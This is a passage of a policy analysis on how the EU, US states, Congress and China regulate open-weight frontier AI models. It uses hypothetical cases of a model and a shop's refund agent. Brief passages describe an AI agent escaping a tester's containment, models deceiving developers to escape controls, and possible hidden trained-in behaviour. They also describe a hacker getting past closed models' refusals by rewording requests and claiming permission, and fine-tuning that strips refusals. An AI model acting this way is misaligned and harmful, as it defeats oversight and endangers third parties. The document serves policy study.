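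### Whether the accord reaches open releases

The accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The quoted text makes no exception for open weights. If Meta or Nvidia trains a frontier model whose weights it plans to publish, the commitments cover the training and any service the company runs on the model, just as they would for a closed model.

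The accord's commitments do little about the publication of weights. The companies promised to monitor models during "deployment", but once a shop downloads the weights, the shop is deploying the model and the developer can't monitor it. The auditor's job is to assess whether the company's controls work as intended. The quoted text doesn't require an auditor to test a model after hostile fine-tuning, finish before the weights are released or approve their release. The accord doesn't cover models from companies that didn't sign, such as Moonshot, Zhipu and Mistral, and it may not cover open models well behind the frontier.

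The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international pledge, has similar gaps. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A developer could therefore skip testing it considered inappropriate without breaking the pledge. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

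### Independence and capacity

Outside testers can depend on a developer even when it doesn't pay them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research. If it publishes a harsh report, it could miss out on the next invitation. METR has published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that this pressure has not silenced it. An auditor under the accord may feel more pressure, because it is hired by the company it examines. Testers of published weights are freer, since a developer that dislikes their results can't take the model away.

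Independent testers can also make mistakes. One by Irregular let Muse Spark 1.1 reach a real company, so a government that requires more outside testing also needs rules for how testers isolate the agents they test.

Few organisations have the people and computers for this work. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said in June that the government had done no preparatory work and hired none of the necessary experts, and called its approvals "almost vibes-based". This is too harsh on CAISI, which had already published careful evaluations, but its leadership was unsettled. Chris Fall became director after Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out within four days.

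CAISI also needed outside help to run the largest models. Hansen, in the trade publication MeriTalk, describes a notice from CAISI's parent agency seeking companies to host open-weight models for its evaluations. The hosts had to get newly released models running quickly, check that they ran correctly and keep none of the test data. Faster hosting shortens the time between a model's release and the first government warning about it. CAISI would still need the developer to hand over the weights before it could test them ahead of release.

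## Legal duties and exemptions

CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model before release, but a law could. Lawmakers first have to decide whom such a law would bind, which they mostly do with thresholds and exemptions. A threshold limits a duty to models, companies or uses above a certain level of computing power, ability, revenue or risk. An exemption frees some of those above the threshold from the duty, such as developers who publish their weights.

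Two imagined cases help compare the results. A San Francisco company with annual revenue of $900 million publishes Heron free of charge under a true open-source licence. Heron is a near-frontier open-weight model that is good at writing exploits. A shop in Dublin then downloads Heron and uses it to run the refund agent from earlier sections.

### What thresholds measure

Computing power is the most common measure, because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. A rough estimate for a training run is

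operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. If Heron uses 200 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 100 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is above the EU's threshold for the riskiest models (10²⁵) and the threshold in California and New York (10²⁶).

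A rival model that reached the same ability with a tenth of the computing would be above the EU's threshold but below the American one. Some strong models fall below both. Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2, 32 billion parameters used at a time and 15.5 trillion training tokens, imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. As training methods improve, the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

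A threshold based on a model's abilities matches the danger more closely, but somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. The voluntary US framework has this problem with its classified hacking benchmark.

Revenue thresholds spare small companies but work poorly for open-weight models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Heron probably cost enough to train, but its developer gives it away and may never earn $500 million from it, so the Act may not cover it.

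Laws can also set the threshold for duties by how a system is used, as the EU does for finished systems. Far fewer duties then apply to an agent that handles retail refunds than to one that decides who gets a loan, even if both run on the same model.

### The EU's duties for model providers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that people build with them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom the model rules cover. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains.

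The provider of such a model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The open-source exemption removes the first two duties and the need for a representative, but the copyright policy and training summary are still required. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence, make no money from the model, and publish its weights, its architecture and information about how to use it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Many open-weight models do not meet the licence requirement. Kimi K3's terms, for example, would not count as free and open-source because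 they require some large businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

A provider loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning that the model's abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of business users. It could therefore designate a model as efficient as Kimi K2, but only after its staff had noticed the model and made a case for designating it.

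Heron is above the threshold, so its free licence does not exempt its developer from the extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties cover open-source models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Heron's developer could be fined up to $27 million.

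The Act lets the company notify the Commission, complete its tests and publish without waiting for permission. The Commission may later order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for Heron that would only take down the official download page. The most important duties for an open-weight model are therefore those that apply before publication, which the developer carries out itself.

### What the Code of Practice asks of open releases

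In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and names four dangers to assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models by the time they release the model.

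The Code has no separate track for open-weight models, but several of its measures affect them. Safeguards against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning must be robust enough for the kind of release the developer plans. The Code suggests staged access, including withholding the weights at first. It also requires the developer to protect the weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them.

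The fine-tuning requirement is severe if taken seriously. Outside teams can break even the best tamper-resistant defences, so Heron's developer could not honestly rely on trained refusals. It would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous skill even after worst-case fine-tuning, or keep the weights closed. But the Code lets the developer make the initial judgement of how much robustness is enough.

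Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive precautions. Europe's most detailed protection against a modified Heron is therefore in the Code, which is voluntary. OpenAI and Mistral, which both publish weights, signed it, but Meta declined in July 2025. A provider that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

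### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For Heron, that threshold is 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose a criminal removes Heron's refusals by training it on 10 million tokens, a generous amount for the purpose. This takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the earlier formula. The criminal would need to do more than three million times as much training to become the model's provider. The rule sensibly avoids treating a hospital that adapts a model to write medical notes as a provider, but it depends on the amount of training, regardless of how dangerous the resulting model is.

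The Commission's threshold does cover some companies. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into the Moonshot model it was built on. If that is right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the original model, or about nine times the Commission's threshold of one third, and Cursor is a provider in its own right.

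### Human oversight of agents

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that alone brings few duties. The heavy duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of regulated products or systems used in one of eight listed areas, such as education, hiring and justice, but not refunds. The Dublin shop has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act does not require anyone to supervise the agent's payments.

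Suppose the shop then lets the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments. Judging a person's creditworthiness is on the list of high-risk uses, so adding this one tool makes the agent high-risk. Because the shop built the agent for its own use, it has the duties of both provider and deployer. The shop must design the agent so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it, and must guard against that person trusting it too readily. It must also assign this oversight to somebody with the necessary training and authority.

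These duties match the controls a careful shop would want anyway. Their weakness is that they depend on fixing the agent's purpose in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's limits and risks stay fairly stable after deployment, an assumption that suits agents poorly. The shop could cross into high-risk use in an afternoon without anyone noticing. An agent can also do serious harm without having a high-risk purpose, for example by breaking into a stranger's server while handling a refund.

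The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. A volunteer who publishes a scaffold under such a licence has no duties under the Act unless the system is high-risk, falls under one of the Act's bans or needs a notice that it is AI. The shop can't use the volunteer's exemption to avoid its own duties.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the start dates of the model rules as they were.

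| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers; the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Human oversight and other duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit and hiring |
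| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products |

The shop could therefore run its instalment agent for another year before the oversight duties apply. Heron's developer gets no such delay.

### European incident reports and liability

Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents. But the Act defines these as failures of AI *systems* that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* shows that this definition suits models poorly. For example, if someone steals a closed model's weights, no system has failed and nobody has been hurt yet. To address this, the Commission interprets "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model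 or its physical infrastructure, but its interpretation does not bind the courts.

The Code gives providers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines help only if the provider learns of the incident, and Heron's developer would probably hear of an attack on a hospital from the news.

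Reporting doesn't compensate victims. The Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist would qualify, but a court might well find that Heron's developer does not, because it hopes to gain customers. A company that sells a product containing Heron is liable for defects whether or not the developer is exempt.

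The directive would not help the shop if the agent wrongly paid out £4,000. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the shop would have to claim under its contracts or ordinary national law.

### California and New York

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), American states shifted from liability towards transparency after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The main result is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.

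SB 53 covers "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses, by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, when they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights. These larger developers must also summarise their risk assessments for each new model. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

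The law doesn't prescribe a test or set a pass mark, so Heron's developer can comply by writing a weak framework and following it. The law is valuable because employees, journalists and the attorney general can compare the company's conduct with its public promises.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for "modification" and "copying", which covers publishing the model's weights. But the law's $500 million revenue test works much like an exemption. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was far below that threshold, so the law would not have required a safety framework for GLM-5.3, however much computing went into it.

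Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- tampering with or theft of weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
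- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal hurt nobody and would probably not qualify. If the law had covered it, the 15-day limit would have brought the report forward by nearly two weeks but would not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to notice the breach.

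New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and no exemption for open weights. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

California has since gone further, with laws signed in 2026 that create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that verify AI models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that on 18 November an expert panel recommended mandatory independent tests, incident reports within 48 hours and a state power to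 order emergency shutdowns. The panel also recommended requiring developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down.

Heron's developer could not demonstrate that once people had downloaded the weights. Applied literally, the rule would ban large open-weight releases. SB 1047 avoided this by limiting its shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, so the duty did not cover the copies that nobody could stop. Legislators who adopt the panel's proposal will have to choose between these outcomes or write a different duty for open weights.

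### Three proposals in Congress

None of the three main federal proposals is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ mainly in what happens before a model is released.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. These would cover risk thresholds, the security of weights, and decisions about release and internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Government-licensed independent organisations would review the developers' work. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With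 doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

The original bill would have overridden much state law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's revised outline of 19 November keeps state laws that give people stronger protections. Transformer notes that the revision still sets no binding federal safety standards, so Heron's developer would largely choose the standard its reviewers apply.

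Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three, it fits open weights best, because officials would decide before release, when a refusal could still keep the model out of circulation. It would also do the most harm if officials were slow or wrong, since nobody could use a harmless model while they deliberated.

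The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement does not distinguish between open and closed models. Transformer adds that government evaluators would work inside AI companies, which would let officials see Heron before its release. It also reports that most measures would take 18 months to start.

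The draft also goes furthest on liability. It would hold developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the refund agent attacked a supplier's server on its own, the supplier might have a claim against Heron's developer. The claim would be harder to win if the shop had fine-tuned the model, because the developer could blame the fine-tuning. The case would also be different if a fraudster directed Heron to attack, because the model would then be doing what its user intended.

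A rival bill, the American AI Security Act by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That default protects companies from endless delay. The government could still act later on a closed model, but it could not undo Heron's release.

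Federal incident rules could also miss incidents like the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act would exclude incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew from does better in that it doesn't require actual harm for an incident to count, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But it leaves out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws include.

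The two sponsors of the American AI Security Act have also announced a bill specifically for AI agents, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have NIST write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, WLRN reports.

Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate. President Trump remains hostile to rules that could slow the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

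### China's rules

China's main binding rules cover AI services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. If Heron's developer ran a chatbot for Chinese users, it would need to register. Publishing the weights is not clearly a service to the public, so companies that download the model and host it for others are easier to regulate.

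The assessment focuses on a model's outputs. Under technical guidance from February 2024, a provider should build a bank of at least 500 questions that its model is expected to refuse. The model should refuse at least 95% of these questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Like other tests of refusal, these tests reveal little about modified copies of the model or about agents.

If the shop served customers in China, its agent would probably count as a public service too. Local officials accept a simpler registration from companies that build on a model that is already registered. The shop would also have to follow the labelling rules for AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025.

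Official guidance goes further on open models and agents, but it is not legally binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025 under the direction of China's internet regulator, warns that faults in open-source base models can spread to whatever people build on them. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned about badly configured OpenClaw agents. It advised organisations to check whether their agents were exposed to the internet and to tighten identity checks and access controls, but it did not ban the agents. The possible "tiered governance" of open-weight models would be a larger change, but it is not yet a rule.

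Like China, many other countries have thin rules in this area. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for overseeing data, supply chains and open-source AI, and fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The report does not represent any government's position.

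### Whether open releases deserve an exemption

Supporters of exemptions argue that a university group releasing model weights earns nothing from them and can't afford a compliance department. If it faced the same paperwork as OpenAI, it might keep its work private, and researchers would lose a model they could study. Supporters also argue that uniform duties would favour large companies over new competitors, because large companies can spread the costs over many customers. And publishing the weights already serves some of the purpose of documentation, because anyone can examine them.

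The argument against exempting open weights is that Heron's developer can't correct a mistake after publication, so an exemption relaxes the rules for the models that most need careful checks beforehand. A free model can also do as much damage as an expensive one, and many of the companies that publish weights are neither small nor charitable.

The first argument is strongest for the thousands of small models that make up most downloads, and the second for the few near the frontier. The EU separates the two groups by withdrawing its open-source exemption from models that pose systemic risk, which is a reasonable compromise. Below that point the exemption waives paperwork, and a developer who has published everything a licence requires has already disclosed much of the same information. The greater danger is that a capable model falls below the thresholds because it was cheap to train or its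 maker earns little, and abolishing the exemption would not correct that fault.

Lawmakers could also assign different duties to open releases, rather than fewer or more. A draft federal statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball provides terms for this, distinguishing models by "distribution mode": open weights, full open source, hosted use and use on a customer's device. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want responsibilities to reflect each party's actual control. By that principle, Heron's developer should do its hardest testing before publication, while it still controls everything, and whoever hosts the model afterwards should do the monitoring.

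The table sets out what each regime requires in the two cases, with the federal proposals included for comparison.

| Regime | Heron's developer | The shop with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, test and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Tell customers it is AI; human oversight only for high-risk uses, from December 2027 |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries, report critical incidents within 15 days | No duties under SB 53 |
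| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same, with reports within 72 hours | No duties under the RAISE Act |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Follow a published framework and accept outside review | The lightest duties, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Get approval before release | Outside the approval rule unless it releases an advanced model of its own |
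| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Admit government evaluators and answer for unintended harm to others | A possible claim against the developer if the agent harms somebody else is the victim's, not the shop's |
| China | Register and pass content tests if it offers Heron to the public as a service | Register and label AI content if the agent serves the Chinese public |

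## What can be done once weights are public

Once Heron's files are on the internet, neither its developer nor a government can recall them. Officials then have to work through the people who host the model, run it, buy it or might be attacked with it.

| Point of influence | Whom it reaches | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face | People who look for a model on well-known sites | Anyone who already has a copy or finds one elsewhere |
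| Cloud providers | People who lack the hardware for a large model | Owners of enough hardware, users of small models, customers of foreign clouds |
| Government purchasing | Agencies and their contractors | Everyone who doesn't sell to the government |
| Disclosure rules | Companies with a reputation to protect | Private users, and companies that don't know which model is inside a product they bought |
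| Resilience of likely targets | Every attacker, whatever model they use | Attackers who find a target that has not improved its defences |

### Hosts and clouds

Hugging Face can delete Heron's page within minutes, but other sites may have the same files. Suppose 50 sites do, and each site's operator has a 95% chance of complying with an order to remove them. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so at least one copy will probably stay up. A determined person can still get the files from that copy, but many others will give up when the usual page is gone.

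A platform could also leave the original Heron online and delete only copies whose safeguards have been removed, like the 7,000 that Casper counted. Unskilled fraudsters would then have to remove the safeguards themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee put the cost of doing this to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing, which would deter some fraudsters but not a ransomware gang.

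Cloud providers have more influence over large models than small ones, because few people can run a large model at home. They can refuse to offer Heron as a service and close the accounts of people who misuse it. They have less control when they rent out bare machines, since they may not know what a customer has loaded.

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips shows how governments could make providers check their customers. Chip exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will give companies from China, Russia, Iran or certain other places more than a set amount of processing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, officials will presume that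 the exporter knew about the access.

The threshold equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Mistral's examples for Large 4 use eight processors, so a gang could run a large model on about 1% of that number. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States. It may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it does almost nothing to stop criminals from using existing ones.

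### The dispute over bans

MacCarthy argues that safety reviews can't be enforced unless the government bans models that fail them. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this objection to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments still ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break the law. MacCarthy expects a ban to push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary people and companies don't shop.

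A gang needs only one copy of Heron, so deleting a thousand others does not hinder it. Child abuse images are also files, but every image that a platform removes does some good, because each copy harms the person in it. Guns are a worse comparison, because somebody has to make and smuggle each one, while anyone can copy a file with almost no effort.

How well a ban works depends on whom it targets. A start-up that sells a coding tool built on Heron has investors, customers and a bank account, so it would almost certainly comply. Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models before any ban applied to it. But the start-up was probably doing no harm with the model, so the ban would mostly burden people who pose little danger.

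These measures would hardly affect a foreign state, which could download Heron on the day of publication and run it in its own data centres. If one of its own companies had built the model, the state could have had the weights earlier. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach facilities abroad and proposes cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and scam centres. An agreement could get a dangerous model off both countries' public platforms, but each government would probably keep its own copy.

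Criminals are the hardest case because their skills vary so much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of AI. Researchers at OALABS learned the hacker's name because he or she had carelessly edited a CV on the server used for the attacks. A ban might well stop someone like this, who would have to find the files, rent foreign servers and set everything up.

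The hacker used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Together, the models flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past each refusal by rewording the request and claiming to have permission. Uren thinks the same person could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local machine. Banning the largest open-weight models would therefore have little effect on simple attacks as long as closed services and smaller models can carry them out. A ban would matter more for skills that only the largest models have.

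Whether a ban deters someone also depends on what they expect to earn. If it adds £5,000 to the cost of an attack, a fraudster hoping to make £2,000 from false refund claims will give up, while a gang expecting a £500,000 ransom will go ahead. MacCarthy is probably right that cutting off platforms and clouds would raise costs for most misusers. But Peng's objection applies to the few who are likely to do the most damage, so a ban would reduce the number of misusers by a larger proportion than it reduced the harm.

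There is no direct evidence of how large either effect would be, because the United States has so far banned Chinese models only from government systems. The nearest comparison is police action against criminal software services. Uren reports that Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, disrupted a program called Bumblebee in May 2024, and that it was back by October. Two other services returned, one within three months and the other within six. Still, the security company Proofpoint found that criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods, and that such disruption made sellers warier about whom they dealt with. Bans on weights would probably achieve less, because a gang has to replace seized servers but keeps a model it has already downloaded, even if the download page is removed.

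### What export controls can do

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still be useful after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if they are applied at chokepoints where officials can still block access.

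The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, takes the stricter view that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because inspectors can check serial numbers and visit warehouses. A hosted model has only a registration form, and a user can fake a location with a commercial VPN. The June directive against Anthropic supports part of this argument, because Khawam notes that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time. But the directive did cut off access, because a single company controlled it, so a hosted model does have a chokepoint, though a crude one.

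For an open-weight model, the developer is that chokepoint only until the weights are published. Officials could require a licence to publish, or limit the chips available for training a successor. They cannot use export controls to retrieve a copy, and those controls do not apply to an American who uses Heron for fraud in Ohio, because nothing is exported. Just Security adds that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

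An American rule from January 2025 shows how awkwardly these controls fit open weights. It required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, and it also covered foreign models trained in facilities built around American chips. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the text was still in the regulations in July 2026, and officials could revive it without writing a new rule. If they did, a company might need a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer but not to publish them for anyone to download.

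### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
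- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, specialised skills or number of uses.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Only four Chinese models had passed the size threshold, including Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a slightly smaller model, but the ranking condition would still cover it if it performed well.

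China's draft export controls on AI have large exceptions for open technology. According to the commerce ministry's answers to journalists, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. New open-source releases of restricted technology would get automatic licences, so companies could export almost as soon as they applied. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps.

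The exemption for public technology is realistic, since no licence could undo the release of Kimi K3. But ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to rush out new models before the rule becomes final. The rule could therefore briefly speed up the spread of the dangerous technology it is meant to contain.

The draft has separate rules for hacking. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and require licences for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model that is very good at finding flaws, and it is unclear how officials would classify its successor. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of the controls was still unsettled.

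Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Companies must state the recipient and the intended use on the form, which nobody can know for a file that anyone may download. So far the system gives Beijing information about releases and a way to stop future ones, but there is no sign that it keeps dangerous models from being published.

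### Purchasing and disclosure

The House committees made 12 recommendations in their November report, most of them about reducing the use of Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees want the government to bar such models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and prohibit the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. These measures would go well beyond the existing orders against DeepSeek.

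The committees also want an American alternative. Uren describes their plan for a national open-weight initiative that would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and the federal government as a guaranteed customer. It would also let them lawfully train on the outputs of American frontier models, which OpenAI and Anthropic would probably resist. Uren thinks the initiative is the best idea in the report because attempts to hold back Chinese developers have not worked as hoped.

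Purchasing rules are easier to enforce than a general ban, because the government can refuse to pay a contractor that breaks them. A large supplier might also drop Chinese models everywhere to avoid running two versions of its product. But a contractor can reliably follow the rules only if it knows which models it is using. The committees warn that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing its origin, as Cursor at first did with Composer 2.

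The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration has considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office discussed the idea. Officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without restricting it, but it was unclear whether the proposal had much support inside the administration.

An Airbnb guest would learn very little from a notice like this. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, so knowing the model's country of origin would not tell the guest where their messages go. A more useful rule would require suppliers to tell their business customers the name and version of every model in a product, whatever country it came from. If CAISI then found that a model was easy to hijack, a bank could check within hours whether it was using that model, though fraudsters would ignore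 both this rule and the notice requirement.

### Safety and dependence

The committees combine two concerns that need different remedies. The safety concern is that someone will use a capable model to do harm, or that the model will do harm on its own. The dependence concern is that American companies will come to rely on a rival country for technology they need. A gang can attack a hospital with either Meta's Muse Spark Open or China's Kimi K3, so banning Chinese models from federal offices would not protect the hospital. Airbnb's use of Qwen to answer guests gives Alibaba influence over an American company, but it does not make criminals more capable.

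A developer under pressure from its government could train hidden behaviour into a model, such as writing flawed code in rare circumstances, and the committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect it. Uren finds this part of their report vague, because any AI system may have security risks that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treats models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats, and checks each file against a digital fingerprint. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the file since its release, but not that the original was safe. Treating the model's actions as untrusted is better protection, and it works for American models too.

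Uren considers dependence the larger risk. A September article in Lawfare also argues that dependence is a larger risk than misuse or censorship, though it accepts that both are real dangers.

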